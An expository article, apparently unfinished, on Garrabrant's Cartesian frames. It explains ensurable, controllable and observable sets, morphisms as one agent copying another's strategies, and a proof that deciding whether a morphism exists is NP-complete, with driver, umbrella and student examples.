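# Comparing agents by whether one can copy another's strategies

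## Agents, environments and outcomes

Decision theory and game theory describe an agent by what it can do, what circumstances it may meet, and what happens when the two combine. Most work in both fields then adds the agent's preferences to determine which choice is best. We can also leave preferences out and ask whether it is possible to tell, without knowing either agent's aims, that one agent is at least as strong as another in the same world.

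One way to compare two agents is to ask whether one can copy the other's strategies. Suppose the first agent can translate every strategy of the second into a strategy of its own that does the same job. Then the first can guarantee whatever the second can, regardless of what either wants. Defining "does the same job" precisely takes some mathematics. Three simpler tests come to mind, but each needs correction.

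The simplest way to compare agents is to count their options, ignoring any that make no difference. A driver with two roads into town, for example, gains nothing when the council gives one of them a second name. Even then, ten different options that all leave the result to the weather may be worth less than one that determines it.

Counting the outcomes an agent might end up in is no better, because a measure has to reflect who decides the outcome. A bystander who only watches the weather may end up in as many outcomes as someone who decides it.

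Payoffs depend on preferences, which the comparison is meant to leave out, and a ranking by payoff can reverse when the preferences change. A high payoff may also just mean that the agent had an easy environment. The comparison should instead hold for any preferences.

### The table

A Cartesian frame is a table that holds the information such a comparison needs. Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild (2021), in *Cartesian Frames*, define a frame over a set W as a triple

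C = (A, E, ·)

where W is the set of outcomes, or possible worlds. The set A contains the agent's options, and an option is one complete way the agent can choose to behave. The set E contains the environment states. Each of these is one complete way everything outside the agent can be, including what other agents choose. The dot is a function from A × E to W: it takes an option a and an environment state e and returns the outcome a·e. When the sets are finite, the frame is a table with options as rows, environment states as columns and outcomes as entries.

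In the example, a driver can take the seaside road or the highway. In sun, the seaside road is quick and has a good view. Under cloud, it is still quick but has no view, and in rain, it has no view and she arrives late. The highway is fast in any weather. Each entry is a number for how much she likes that result.

| | rain | cloud | sun |
|---|---|---|---|
| seaside road | 1 | 5 | 7 |
| highway | 5 | 5 | 5 |

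This resembles a payoff table from a decision theory textbook, but it has no probabilities for the weather, so it cannot be used to settle which road she should take. Garrabrant and colleagues list probability and a proper treatment of utility as things still to add. The entries need not be numbers, and in most of the examples below they are plain descriptions of what happened. The frame records only what the agent could do, so working out what it should or will do requires another theory.

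More than one table can also describe the same events. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher who summarised the framework in his Alignment Newsletter, gives the example of a sports team. If the team is the agent, the environment is the playing field and the opposing side. If a single player is the agent, the environment also includes that player's teammates. Each table is called a "frame" because it is one way of dividing the world. "Cartesian" refers to Descartes, who drew a sharp line between the mind and everything else. A frame draws a similar line, but using one doesn't require believing that the line exists in nature.

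### Ensuring, preventing, controlling and observing

A property of the world is a set of outcomes. For instance, "the driver is at least moderately happy" is the set {5, 7}. Given a frame and a set S of outcomes, four definitions describe what the agent can do about S.

- S is *ensurable* if some option a gives a·e ∈ S for every environment state e. One whole row of the table lies inside S.
- S is *preventable* if some option a gives a·e ∉ S for every e. One whole row lies outside S.
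- S is *controllable* if it is both ensurable and preventable.
- S is *observable* if, for any two options a₀ and a₁, the agent also has an option that amounts to "if S, then a₀, otherwise a₁". Formally, there is an option a such that for every e, a·e = a₀·e when a·e lies in S, and a·e = a₁·e when it does not.

The driver can ensure {5} by taking the highway. She cannot prevent {5}, because the seaside road also yields a 5 when it is cloudy. She controls nothing in this table, even though she is free to choose her road. This is because control depends on how finely the table describes the world, and this table counts a 5 by the sea and a 5 on the highway as the same outcome. If the entries also recorded the road, she would control the set of highway outcomes.

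Garrabrant (2020) applies the definitions to a smaller example in the talk slides *Cartesian Frames*. The weather is either rain or sun, and the agent either carries an umbrella or does not. There are four possible outcomes: ur (umbrella, rain), us (umbrella, sun), nr (no umbrella, rain) and ns (no umbrella, sun). In the first version, the agent chooses without knowing the weather.

| | rain | sun |
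|---|---|---|
| umbrella | ur | us |
| no umbrella | nr | ns |

The ensurable sets are the two rows, {ur, us} and {nr, ns}, and every set that contains one of them, namely the four sets of three outcomes and W. Only the two rows are controllable, because the agent can only control whether "I have an umbrella" is true. The only observable sets are the empty set and W, which are observable in every frame. Rain is not observable, because that would require an option that yields ur in rain and ns in sun, and the agent has no such option.

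In the second version, the agent sees the weather before it chooses. The environment states and outcomes are the same, but the agent has two more options.

| | rain | sun |
|---|---|---|
| umbrella | ur | us |
| no umbrella | nr | ns |
| umbrella only if rain | ur | ns |
| umbrella only if sun | nr | us |

The sets {ur, ns} and {nr, us} are now also ensurable and controllable, since the agent can guarantee that its umbrella matches the weather or that it does not. Rain, the set {ur, nr}, and sun, the set {us, ns}, become observable because, for any two rows, some row has the same outcome as the first in rain and the same outcome as the second in sun.

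| | chooses blind | sees the weather |
|---|---|---|
| options | 2 | 4 |
| outcomes that occur in the table | 4 | 4 |
| ensurable sets | 7 | 9 |
| controllable sets | 2 | 4 |
| observable sets | 2 | 4 |

The second line shows the problem with counting outcomes. Both agents may end up in any of the four, although one can clearly do more.

"Observable" has a narrower meaning here than in ordinary speech. A property is observable if the agent can condition its choice on it in every possible way, which has nothing to do with looking or knowing. Shah calls this a very black-or-white criterion, since a single missing conditional option makes a property unobservable. An agent with only one option observes everything, because "if S, then a, otherwise a" is just a. For example, an agent that must carry the umbrella whatever happens observes the rain. If it could also leave the umbrella at home, it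 would be the blind agent above, which does not observe the rain. Extra options can make a property unobservable, although they never take away anything the agent could ensure or control, so a longer list of observables is a poor sign of strength on its own.

No agent can both control and observe the same property if there is at least one environment state. Suppose S is observable and some column contains outcomes both inside and outside S. In that column, some option a₀ has an outcome outside S and some option a₁ has an outcome inside S. Because S is observable, the agent must also have the option "if S, then a₀, otherwise a₁". That option's outcome in the column would have to be outside S if it were inside, and inside S if it were outside, which is impossible. So every column must lie wholly inside or wholly outside S. If S were also controllable, one row would lie wholly inside S and another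 wholly outside, so every column would contain both kinds of outcome, which is a contradiction. In the umbrella case, the agent cannot condition its choice to carry an umbrella on whether it carries one.

Counting controllable sets can also understate what an agent can do. Garrabrant adds to the second version a third environment state, in which a meteor strikes before the agent is born and the outcome is m whatever the option. Every row now contains m, so every ensurable set contains m and no preventable set does. No set is therefore controllable, although in rain and sun the agent can do exactly what it could before. Its ensurable sets still reflect some of this ability, because it can guarantee that either the meteor strikes or its umbrella matches the weather. *Introduction to Cartesian Frames*, the forum post in which Garrabrant first set out the theory, addresses the problem with an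 operation that deletes environment states by assumption. Assuming that no meteor strikes restores the controllable sets.

### Why duplicate rows and columns do not count

Two rows with identical entries give the agent the same option, and two columns with identical entries affect every option in the same way. Two frames are *equivalent* (technically, biextensionally equivalent) if removing such duplicates leaves the same table, apart from the names of the rows and columns. This fixes the problem with counting options, because the road with two names produces a duplicate row, which is removed.

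Describing the outcomes in less detail often creates duplicate columns. In an example from Garrabrant and colleagues, a person chooses whether to ask for chocolate, and the kitchen has only oranges, only apples, oranges and chocolate, or apples and chocolate. If each outcome is the snack the person gets, the columns for the four possible kitchens all differ.

| | oranges | apples | oranges, chocolate | apples, chocolate |
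|---|---|---|---|---|
| ask | orange | apple | chocolate | chocolate |
| don't ask | orange | apple | orange | apple |

Suppose now that only enjoyment matters, and that either fruit is worth 2 and chocolate 3. Replacing each snack by its value gives:

| | oranges | apples | oranges, chocolate | apples, chocolate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ask | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| don't ask | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The first two columns are now the same, and so are the last two. Deleting one of each pair leaves:

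| | fruit only | fruit and chocolate |
|---|---|---|
| ask | 2 | 3 |
| don't ask | 2 | 2 |

Duplicates can be deleted in any order with the same result. Garrabrant's post *Biextensional Equivalence* also defends deleting them on philosophical grounds, arguing that the lists of options and environment states are partly artefacts of how someone drew the table, so the focus should be on differences between outcomes. In his example, an agent chooses whether to go for a walk and, separately, whether to think of green or red, which gives it four options. Two of these are duplicates if the outcomes do not record thoughts, but anyone who believes the colour matters can keep all four by recording the colour in the outcomes.

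### Options that last

An option need not be a single act. "Umbrella only if rain" is a policy, a rule for what to do in each case. The table doesn't determine which options are basic. One could start with carrying and not carrying and build the other two from them, or just as well start with "match the rain" and "match the sun" and build carrying and not carrying from those.

The same method lets a frame represent play over time. Its rows are complete plans, as in the tables game theorists routinely make from games with successive moves, and its outcomes are whole histories. *Time in Cartesian Frames*, the last post of Garrabrant's series, gives an example in which two players write a three-digit binary number. Yosef picks the first digit, Zoe the second, and Yosef the third. A plan for Yosef combines one of two first digits with one of four rules for the third (always 0, always 1, copy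 Zoe's digit, or reverse it), so he has eight options. Zoe can write 0, write 1, copy Yosef's first digit, or reverse it, and these four plans are the environment states Yosef faces.

Zoe's digit is not observable in this table. Observability requires that Yosef's whole plan can depend on the digit, but he can use it only when he picks the third digit, not the first. Zoe's digit becomes observable if we count Yosef's first digit, once chosen, as part of the environment. The environment states are then the four possible pairs of opening digits, and Yosef's options are the sixteen rules that assign a third digit to each pair. In general, when we count an agent's past moves as part of the environment, the agent can lose but never gain controllable sets, and can gain but never lose observable sets.

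### Where the framework comes from

Scott Garrabrant, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, published the theory as twelve posts on the AI Alignment Forum between 22 October and 11 November 2020. His 2021 paper with Daniel Herrmann and Josiah Lopez-Wild presents part of it to philosophers. Garrabrant wanted to replace the standard picture in which an agent with fixed inputs and outputs exchanges signals with an environment. In his version, one works out inputs, outputs and time from the table.

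Garrabrant notes that Cartesian frames are exactly Chu spaces, an older mathematical structure, under a new name that marks the interpretation. Michael Barr's *The Chu Construction* traces the idea to George Mackey's 1945 work on pairs of vector spaces. Barr came across such pairs in textbooks while studying duality, the kind of symmetry that lets two sides of a structure trade places. He saw that the construction did not depend on vector spaces and had his student Po-Hsiang Chu check the details for a master's thesis, which Chu finished in 1978. Barr says that he and almost everyone else then forgot about it until linear logic, which Jean-Yves Girard introduced in 1987, turned out to need such structures.

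The interpretation of frames as games also predates Garrabrant. In *Games semantics for linear logic*, Lafont and Streicher (1991) define a game as a set of strategies, a set of co-strategies and a bracket that evaluates one against the other, which is a frame under different terminology. *Coalgebras, Chu Spaces, and Representations of Physical Systems* (2009) lists further proposed uses in concurrency, hardware verification and fuzzy systems. The literature on Chu spaces already included morphisms, which are pairs of maps between the spaces. Garrabrant added the interpretation of a morphism as a statement that one agent is at least as strong as another.

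### Choice as the starting point

A frame assumes an agent that can choose any of its rows. Shah points out that because the framework takes choice as basic, it does not apply directly to deterministic physical laws, under which only one thing ever happens. It is meant for someone who has already decided to treat part of the world as making choices. He warns readers not to expect a method for finding agents within a neural network.

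Shah's own example shows that the definitions can easily be misused. In it, the atmosphere "chooses" whether to trap sunlight, and the ice sheets either melt or don't. The world is hot if both happen, neutral if exactly one does, and cool if neither does. By the definitions, the atmosphere can ensure that the world is neutral or warmer, can prevent it from being hot, and controls nothing. The calculation is correct, but Shah adds that nobody should model the atmosphere as an agent. That judgement cannot be derived from the table of options and outcomes. Anyone who compares two real systems in this way must first decide what counts as an option for each, and a different decision can change which one is stronger.

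## How one agent copies another's strategies

Let C = (A, E, ·) and D = (B, F, ⋆) be two Cartesian frames over the same outcomes. For D's agent to copy C's agent, it needs an option to use in place of each option C's agent has. It also needs a way to treat each state of its environment as one that C's agent could have met, because an outcome depends on both the option and the state of the environment.

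Garrabrant and colleagues put both requirements into one definition. A *morphism* from C to D is a pair of functions

g : A → B and h : F → E

such that, for every option a in A and every state f in F,

a·h(f) = g(a)⋆f.

The right-hand side is the outcome when D's agent plays its substitute g(a) and its environment is in state f. The left-hand side is the outcome C's agent would have got by playing a in state h(f). The two outcomes must be identical, not just equally good, because the frames contain no preferences for judging how good an outcome is.

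In *Additive Operations on Cartesian Frames*, the second post of his series, Garrabrant interprets a morphism from C to D as meaning that D's agent is at least as strong as C's. He describes the morphism as a way for D's agent to "strategy-steal" from C's, a game theory term for using another player's strategy as one's own.

### Why one function runs backwards

The function g maps C's options to D's, while h goes in the opposite direction, mapping D's states to C's. An example shows what would go wrong if both went the same way. One driver has a highway that never closes and always gives her a 5. A second driver has a highway that is sometimes closed for repairs, and she gets a 1 when it is.

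| first driver | open |
|---|---|
| highway | 5 |

| second driver | open | closed |
|---|---|---|
| highway | 5 | 1 |

If the definition of copying required only a function from the first driver's states to the second's, it would be too weak, because the function could miss some of the states the second driver faces, and those could be the bad ones. For example, mapping "open" to "open" would satisfy this definition because the outcomes agree, but the second driver cannot guarantee a 5, which the first driver can.

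The backward function must match every state that the copier might meet with a state that the copied agent might meet. Here it would have to match "closed" with a state in which the first driver gets a 1. No such state exists, so there is no morphism from the first driver's frame to the second's. There is a morphism in the other direction, because the first driver can copy the second by treating her road as the second driver's road on a day when it is open.

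The definition also requires the state h(f) to depend only on f, so the same state of C's game has to work for all of C's options. D's agent can be thought of as running a pretend version of C's game alongside its own. When f occurs in the real game, h(f) occurs in the pretend one, and any option C's agent might choose there must lead to the same outcome as D's matching option does in the real game. The pretend state can't change with the option, because then the agent could pick its circumstances to suit its choice, which agents can't do in a real environment.

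### The table in between

A morphism also defines a third frame, with C's options as rows and D's states as columns. The outcome for option a and state f is a·h(f), which equals g(a)⋆f by definition. Garrabrant describes this frame as an interface that lets C's agent play D's game while still thinking it is playing its own.

We can build this table from either C or D. To build it from C, we keep all the rows and, for each state f of D, write down the column h(f). Some of C's columns may be left out, and others may appear more than once. To build it from D, we keep all the columns and, for each option a of C, write down the row g(a). A morphism exists exactly when some choice of columns from C and some choice of rows from D produce the same table.

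This construction splits the copying into two steps. The step from C to the middle table can remove states of the environment, and the step from the middle table to D can add options. Duplicate rows and columns don't matter, for the same reasons as before. So an agent can become stronger in this sense only by having more options or facing fewer states of the environment.

If D's agent can copy C's, and a third agent can copy D's, then the third agent can copy C's by translating the option forwards twice and its own state backwards twice. Every agent can also copy itself by leaving both unchanged. "At least as strong" is therefore like "at least as tall" in these two respects, although it differs in others.

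### A driver with a third road

The driver in the earlier example can take the seaside road or the highway. Garrabrant and colleagues also consider a case where she discovers a third road, through the countryside. It has a nice view, is as fast as the highway in any weather, and is always worth 6 to her.

| | rain | cloud | sun |
|---|---|---|---|
| seaside road | 1 | 5 | 7 |
| highway | 5 | 5 | 5 |
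| country road | 6 | 6 | 6 |

In the morphism from the two-road frame to this one, the function g sends each road to itself, and h sends each kind of weather to itself. Every entry agrees because the first two rows of the new table are the old table.

There is no morphism from the three-road table back to the two-road table. It would need a map h that assigns some weather in the three-road table to each kind of weather in the two-road table. The country road is worth 6 whichever weather h assigns, so the driver with two roads would need a road worth 6 in rain, cloud and sun. She has no such road, so the driver with three roads is strictly stronger.

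The driver's advantage doesn't depend on 6 being more than 5. The same argument would apply if the country road were a swamp worth 0 in any weather. She would still be stronger for having it, because she could guarantee a journey worth 0, which she couldn't do before. If the country road were worth 5 in any weather, it would only duplicate the highway, and neither driver would be stronger.

There is another morphism between the two frames besides the obvious one. Let h send every kind of weather to cloud, and let g send both roads to the highway. Both of the old roads are worth 5 in cloud, and the highway is worth 5 in any weather, so the equation holds everywhere. The driver with three roads "copies" the seaside road by taking the highway, as if it were always cloudy. *Cartesian frames definitions*, a glossary of the series, treats two morphisms as equivalent, and calls them *homotopic*,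 if the g of the first and the h of the second also form a morphism. This happens exactly when the two morphisms have the same middle table. The obvious morphism has the old driver's table in the middle and the other has a table of fives, so they are two different ways of copying.

The driver with two roads can copy a driver who has only the highway. The highway-only driver can also copy the driver with two roads, by pretending that it is always cloudy and taking the highway whichever road she is supposed to be copying. Oddly, each driver is then at least as strong as the other, although one has a choice that the other lacks and deleting duplicates can't turn one table into the other.

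An agent can be stronger because it has more options or because its environment can do less to interfere, and here each driver is stronger in one of these ways. The driver with two roads has more options. The driver with one road is in the same position as a driver with two roads who has been promised clouds, since the only possible outcome for either is a 5. Garrabrant acknowledges in *Additive Operations on Cartesian Frames* that his phrase "at least as strong" conflates the two kinds of strength. The same thing happens whenever the agent being copied has some state in which its choice makes no difference and the copier can guarantee the outcome of that state. The claim that a morphism exists can therefore be quite weak, so it helps to look at what h does.

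### Two gains that cannot be ranked

In Garrabrant's example, a student must decide whether to stay up late studying for a test. If she doesn't study, she gets a C+. If she studies, she may oversleep and get a D. If she wakes up in time, she gets an A if her teacher is typical or a B if her teacher is unusually demanding. The grades D, A and B are only illustrative. Any three different grades would work, as long as none of them is a C+ or an A+.

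| student today | oversleeps | typical teacher | demanding teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| study | D | A | B |
| don't study | C+ | C+ | C+ |

Yesterday she also had the option of copying a classmate's answers during the test, which would have guaranteed an A+. This option was a third row in her table until she decided not to cheat.

| student yesterday | oversleeps | typical teacher | demanding teacher |
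|---|---|---|---|
| study | D | A | B |
| don't study | C+ | C+ | C+ |
| cheat | A+ | A+ | A+ |

If the student knows today that the teacher is demanding, her table loses the column for a typical teacher.

| informed student | oversleeps | demanding teacher |
|---|---|---|
| study | D | B |
| don't study | C+ | C+ |

Both changes make the student stronger than the ordinary student of today. Yesterday's student can copy today's by not cheating. The informed student can also copy today's, because g maps each option to itself and h maps each of the two remaining states to itself. Garrabrant describes this second gain as a promise from the environment, meaning a guarantee that certain states will not occur. He points out that such a promise doesn't necessarily leave an agent better off, since the states it rules out may include good ones. The informed student, for example, has lost her chance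 of an A.

Neither student can copy the other, so we can't rank the two gains this way. The informed student cannot copy yesterday's student because none of her options gives an A+ in both states. Yesterday's student might still have a typical teacher, in which case studying gets her an A. To copy the informed student, she would have to treat "typical teacher" as one of the informed student's two states. Studying leads to a D in the first state and a B in the second. Neither grade appears in her column for a typical teacher, so none of her options could produce it.

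The two students are *incomparable*, because the definition gives no way to weigh an extra option against a promise. We could weigh them by adding preferences and probabilities, but then the answer would depend on how much a student wants an A+ and how likely a typical teacher is. A student with both the extra option and the promise would be at least as strong as either of them.

Two agents are usually incomparable. Garrabrant notes that two large frames picked at random will typically have no morphisms between them. If two tables of ten rows and ten columns are filled at random from ten equally likely outcomes, the chance of a morphism from the first to the second is about one in 10¹⁷. Almost all of that chance comes from the degenerate case in which one outcome fills a whole column of the first table and a whole row of the second. These comparisons are therefore informative mainly for agents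 that already have a lot in common, such as one agent before and after a decision.

### Searching for a morphism

For finite frames, there is a mechanical way to find out whether D's agent can copy C's.

1. Pick a function h from D's states to C's states.
2. For each option a of C, write down the outcomes a·h(f), one for each state f of D. This is the row of a "pulled back" along h.
3. Check whether every pulled-back row is a row of D. If so, let g(a) be the matching option, and the pair (g, h) is a morphism.
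4. Otherwise, try another h. If every h fails, there is no morphism.

We don't need to search for g separately, because once h is fixed, we can check whether each pulled-back row appears in D. There are |E|^|F| candidates for h, one for each way of assigning a state of C to every state of D. For the drivers with two and three roads, that makes 3³ = 27. Exactly two of them pass, the one that leaves the weather unchanged and the one that turns everything to cloud. The seaside row has a different entry for each kind of weather, so its pulled-back row determines h completely. The only rows of the new table it can be pulled back to are 1, 5, 7 and 5, 5, 5, so no other candidate can pass.

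After swapping rows and columns, one can pick g first and then look for matching columns. This works because the definition treats agent and environment symmetrically: D's agent is at least as strong as C's exactly when C's environment, viewed as an agent, is at least as strong as D's. There are |B|^|A| candidates for g, which is only 3² = 9 for the drivers, so it is quicker to search the side with fewer candidates.

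A quick check can sometimes rule out a morphism without a search. The column h(f) may contain only outcomes that also appear in column f of D, because D's agent has to be able to produce them in that state. If some column of D has no possible partner in C, there is no morphism. Yesterday's student could not copy the informed one because her own column for a typical teacher had no partner.

Without such a shortcut, the number of candidates for h soon grows too large to check. With twenty states on each side, there are 20²⁰, or about 10²⁶. Garrabrant wrote that he knew of no efficient method that always works and conjectured that the problem might be NP-complete. He raised the question again in a comment under *Time in Cartesian Frames*, calling it a random open question that didn't seem that important.

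### Why no fast method is likely to exist

A yes-or-no problem is in NP if a computer can quickly check a proposed proof of "yes", meaning in a time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. A problem in NP is NP-complete if every other problem in NP can be quickly translated into it. A fast method for one NP-complete problem would therefore give a fast method for all of them, and most computer scientists believe that no such method exists.

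Deciding whether there is a morphism from one finite frame to another is NP-complete. The problem is in NP because checking a proposed g and h takes only one comparison for each pair of an option of C and a state of D.

For the other half, we translate a problem known to be NP-complete into a question about morphisms. A graph is a set of points (vertices), some of them joined by lines (edges). The three-colouring problem is to decide whether we can colour each vertex red, green or blue so that no edge joins two vertices of the same colour. We build C and D so that h has to be a colouring and the rows of D allow only colourings that obey this rule.

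The frame C has three columns for each vertex, one for each colour that the vertex could have. The frame D has one column for each vertex. For a graph with just two vertices, u and v, and an edge between them, C is

| C | u, red | u, green | u, blue | v, red | v, green | v, blue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| name | u | u | u | v | v | v |
| edge uv | red | green | blue | red | green | blue |

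and D is

| D | u | v |
|---|---|---|
| name | u | v |
| edge uv, first way | red | green |
| edge uv, second way | red | blue |
| edge uv, third way | green | red |
| edge uv, fourth way | green | blue |
| edge uv, fifth way | blue | red |
| edge uv, sixth way | blue | green |

In a larger graph, each frame still has a single "name" row, which returns the vertex. Each edge uv adds one row to C and six to D. The row in C returns the colour, tagged with uv, in the columns for u and v, and a blank in all other columns. D has one row for each way of giving u and v different colours, with the same tag and with blanks at all other vertices. Vertex names, tagged colours and the blank are all different outcomes.

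Now suppose that (g, h) is a morphism from C to D. The name row of C, pulled back along h, must be a row of D. Its entries are vertex names, so it must be the name row of D, which has u in column u for every vertex u. Hence h sends each vertex to one of that vertex's three columns in C, and so picks a colour for each vertex.

Pulling back the row of C for an edge uv gives a row with the colour of u in column u, the colour of v in column v, and blanks elsewhere. This row must match one of the six rows that D has for the edge, which are exactly the rows in which the two colours differ, so h colours the graph correctly. Conversely, any correct colouring gives an h for which every row of C, when pulled back, matches a row of D. A morphism therefore exists exactly when the graph has a three-colouring.

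In the small example, there are 6² = 36 candidates for h. The name row leaves nine of them and the edge row leaves six, which are the correct ways to colour two joined vertices.

The translation takes little computation. It turns a graph with n vertices and m edges into one table with m + 1 rows and 3n columns and another with 6m + 1 rows and n columns. A fast method for finding morphisms would therefore also give a fast method for colouring graphs, so Garrabrant's conjecture is correct.

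The proof concerns the worst case and uses tables constructed to make the problem hard. In practice, people who compare two agents often already have an h in mind, because both agents face the same weather or the same opponent, and they can check that h quickly. If it fails, a less natural h may still work, and ruling out every h may take a long search. A single working h shows that one agent can copy another, but there may be no short way to show that it cannot.

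The size of the tables is a separate and probably worse difficulty. An option is a complete plan, so an agent that sees five binary signals and then makes one binary choice has 2³² options, or more than four billion. Even a method that was fast relative to the size of the table would be slow for such an agent. Finding a morphism then requires reasoning about how the plans are built.

### What changes when outcomes are coarser

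All of this assumes a fixed list of outcomes, and someone has to decide how detailed that list is.

We merge outcomes, as in the earlier example of the snacks and their values, by applying a function p that turns each entry w of the table into a coarser outcome p(w). Merging preserves every morphism, so an agent that can copy another's strategies with the detailed outcomes can also copy them with the coarser ones. This is because if a·h(f) and g(a)⋆f are equal, then p(a·h(f)) and p(g(a)⋆f) are equal too, so the same g and h still work.

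Merging can also create morphisms. There was no morphism from the frame with three roads to the frame with two because of the row of sixes. Suppose we call both 5 and 6 "fine".

| | rain | cloud | sun |
|---|---|---|---|
| seaside road | 1 | fine | 7 |
| highway | fine | fine | fine |
| country road | fine | fine | fine |

The country road is now a duplicate of the highway. The driver with two roads can copy the country road by taking the highway, so the two drivers are equally strong.

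The change is larger for the students' grades if we count only whether the student passes, with a D as a fail and every other grade as a pass. The cheating row becomes a row of passes, like the row for not studying. The columns for a typical and a demanding teacher become identical, so knowing which teacher she has makes no difference. Once we delete the duplicate rows and columns, all three students have the same table.

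| any of the three students | oversleeps | wakes up in time |
|---|---|---|
| study | fail | pass |
| don't study | pass | pass |

Two students who could not be ranked by their grades are equally strong when we look only at whether they pass. If we merge all outcomes into one, any agent can copy any other, as long as each has at least one option and at least one environment state.

If D's agent can copy C's at one level of detail, it can therefore do so at every coarser level, but it may no longer be able to when we add detail. This also means that an inability to copy persists as we add detail, though it may disappear when we merge outcomes. Garrabrant and colleagues connect levels of description with Leonard Savage's problem of small worlds in decision theory, which is the question of what guarantees that the best act in a simplified description is still the best in a fuller one. Copying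 has no such guarantee, because an agent that can copy another in the simplified description may be unable to in the fuller one.

Too much detail in the outcomes can also make the comparison useless. Suppose Ann and Bob drive identical cars on the same roads in the same weather. If the outcomes record who was driving, then "Ann arrives on time" and "Bob arrives on time" are different outcomes, so no entry in Ann's table appears in Bob's, and neither can copy anything the other does. If we leave out the names, the two drivers are equally strong.

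## What the copying agent gains and what it does not

A short proof shows that an agent that can copy another's strategies can guarantee everything the other can, so its guaranteed payoff is at least as high. But an agent may be able to guarantee everything another can, and more, without being able to copy it.

### Guarantees carry over

Let (g, h) be a morphism from C to D, and suppose that C's agent can ensure S by playing a. Then a·e lies in S for every state e of C, including every state of the form h(f). So for every state f of D,

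g(a)⋆f = a·h(f) ∈ S,

and D's agent can ensure S by playing g(a). The same argument, applied to the outcomes outside S, shows that D's agent can prevent whatever C's can. It can therefore also control whatever C's can.

*Controllables and Observables, Revisited* (Garrabrant, 2020) reaches the same result by treating a guarantee as a simple case of copying. The agent being copied is a bystander with only one option and a promise that the outcome will lie in S. Its table has a single row, with one entry for each outcome in S. An agent can ensure S exactly when it can copy this bystander. So if C's agent can copy the bystander and D's agent can copy C's, D's agent can also copy the bystander.

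This gives a quick way to show that no morphism exists. In a comment under the post, Rob Bensinger tried to list every frame with a morphism to the table with rows (w₀, w₁) and (w₂, w₃). His list included the same table with its rows and columns swapped. Garrabrant ruled that one out because its agent can ensure sets that the original agent cannot. For example, its agent can ensure {w₀, w₂} by choosing the row (w₀, w₂), but every row of the original table contains a world outside that set.

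The test also gives a shorter proof that the two students cannot be ranked. Only yesterday's student can ensure an A+, and only the informed student can ensure that she gets either a D or a B.

### Payoffs, with and without a coin

Suppose that a utility function u assigns a payoff to each outcome, and that both tables are finite. An agent's guaranteed payoff is the most it can be sure of getting from a single option:

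v(C) = maxₐ minₑ u(a·e).

If v(C) = t, then C's agent can ensure the set of outcomes worth at least t. D's agent can ensure this set too, so v(D) ≥ v(C). This holds for every u, so we don't need to know what either agent wants.

Conversely, suppose that D's guaranteed payoff is at least C's for every utility function. Take any set S that C's agent can ensure, and let u be 1 on S and 0 elsewhere. Then v(C) = 1, so v(D) = 1, and D's agent can ensure S as well. Comparing ensurable sets is therefore the same as comparing guaranteed payoffs for every utility function.

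An agent can sometimes guarantee more on average by choosing at random. Suppose that C's agent plays each option a with probability p(a), and that the environment cannot see the draw in advance. D's agent can make the same draw and play g(a). Its expected payoff in state f is

Σₐ p(a) u(g(a)⋆f) = Σₐ p(a) u(a·h(f)).

The right-hand side is the payoff C's agent would expect in state h(f), so it is at least the lowest payoff C's agent could expect in any state. D's agent can therefore guarantee at least as high an average payoff as C's agent can.

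This last step relies on h(f) being the same for every option. If each option had its own pretend state, the right-hand side would combine payoffs from different states, and C's agent might be unable to get that combination.

### More guarantees without a morphism

In matching pennies, two players each show one side of a coin. One wins if the sides match, and the other wins if they differ. Here, y stands for a win for the player whose options are the rows, and x stands for a loss for that player.

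| C: matching pennies | heads | tails |
|---|---|---|
| heads | y | x |
| tails | x | y |

| D: no choice | only state |
|---|---|
| only option | x |

C's agent can ensure {x, y} but not {x} or {y}. D's agent can ensure {x} as well as {x, y}, but there is still no morphism from C to D. The function h would have to match D's only state with one of C's columns, but both columns contain a y, which D's agent can never produce.

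Unlike D's agent, C's agent can raise its guaranteed average by randomising. Let y be worth 1 and x be worth 0. Neither agent can guarantee more than 0 with a single option. But if C's agent tosses a fair coin to decide which side to show, it wins half the time whatever the other player does, so its guaranteed average is 1/2. D's agent always gets 0.

D's agent can copy either of C's options, but not both at once. To copy "heads", it can treat its only state as "tails", where "heads" gives x. To copy "tails", it can treat the same state as "heads". Copying both would require its one state to stand for two different columns.

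The same is true in general. Every set that C's agent can ensure is ensurable in D exactly when each option a of C has a substitute g(a) and its own function hₐ with

a·hₐ(f) = g(a)⋆f for every state f.

To see this, take the set of outcomes in row a. C's agent can ensure this set, so some row of D stays inside it. Let g(a) be the option for that row. In each state f, g(a) gives an outcome that also appears in row a, so let hₐ(f) be a column where row a has that outcome. Conversely, the preservation proof above still works with a separate hₐ for each option. A morphism has the stronger requirement that a single h work for all the options.

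This difference also affects how hard the two comparisons are. To compare ensurable sets, we only have to check that each row of C has a row of D whose outcomes all appear in it. A computer can do this quickly, whereas deciding whether a morphism exists is NP-complete. In the tables built from graphs in the previous section, D's agent can ensure everything C's can whatever the graph looks like, but it can copy C's agent only if the graph has a three-colouring.

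Even guaranteed averages don't settle whether a morphism exists. Consider an agent with four options and three states:

| | state 1 | state 2 | state 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| safe | x | x | x |
| first gamble | x | y | y |
| second gamble | y | x | y |
| third gamble | y | y | x |

If the agent with four options likes x at least as much as y, it can guarantee x by taking the safe option. If it prefers y, it can choose among the three gambles with equal probability and get y two times in three, whatever the state. A player of matching pennies can guarantee its preferred outcome only half the time. The agent with four options therefore does better under every utility function that distinguishes x from y, and equally well under the rest.

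It still cannot copy the player. The two rows of matching pennies are opposites, and they remain opposites when we pull them back along any h. A morphism would therefore need two rows of the larger table to give opposite outcomes in every state, and no two do. This matters little to someone who cares only about guaranteed payoffs, so a morphism is a stricter requirement than they need.

### The same comparison in game theory

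Game theorists already described ensurable sets with an *effectivity function*, which gives, for each group of players, the sets of outcomes that the group can guarantee by acting together. For a single agent facing an environment, the function gives the agent's ensurable sets. Hervé Moulin and Bezalel Peleg used effectivity functions to study collective decisions, and Marc Pauly based a logic of group power on them. Logicians who study games often treat two games as equivalent for a player who can ensure the same sets in both.

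By this standard, playing matching pennies is equivalent to watching someone else toss a coin. The watcher's table has a single row, (x, y), and both agents can ensure {x, y} and nothing smaller. The player can copy the watcher by always showing heads, but the watcher cannot copy the player, because neither of the watcher's columns contains both outcomes. Their ensurable sets are the same because those sets depend only on the outcomes each option can lead to by itself.

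### Chances that depend on a helpful environment

Morphisms have a limitation of their own, which *Additive Operations on Cartesian Frames* illustrates with a handshake. The outcome y is a handshake, which happens only if both sides offer a hand, and x is no handshake.

| handshake | other side offers | other side refuses |
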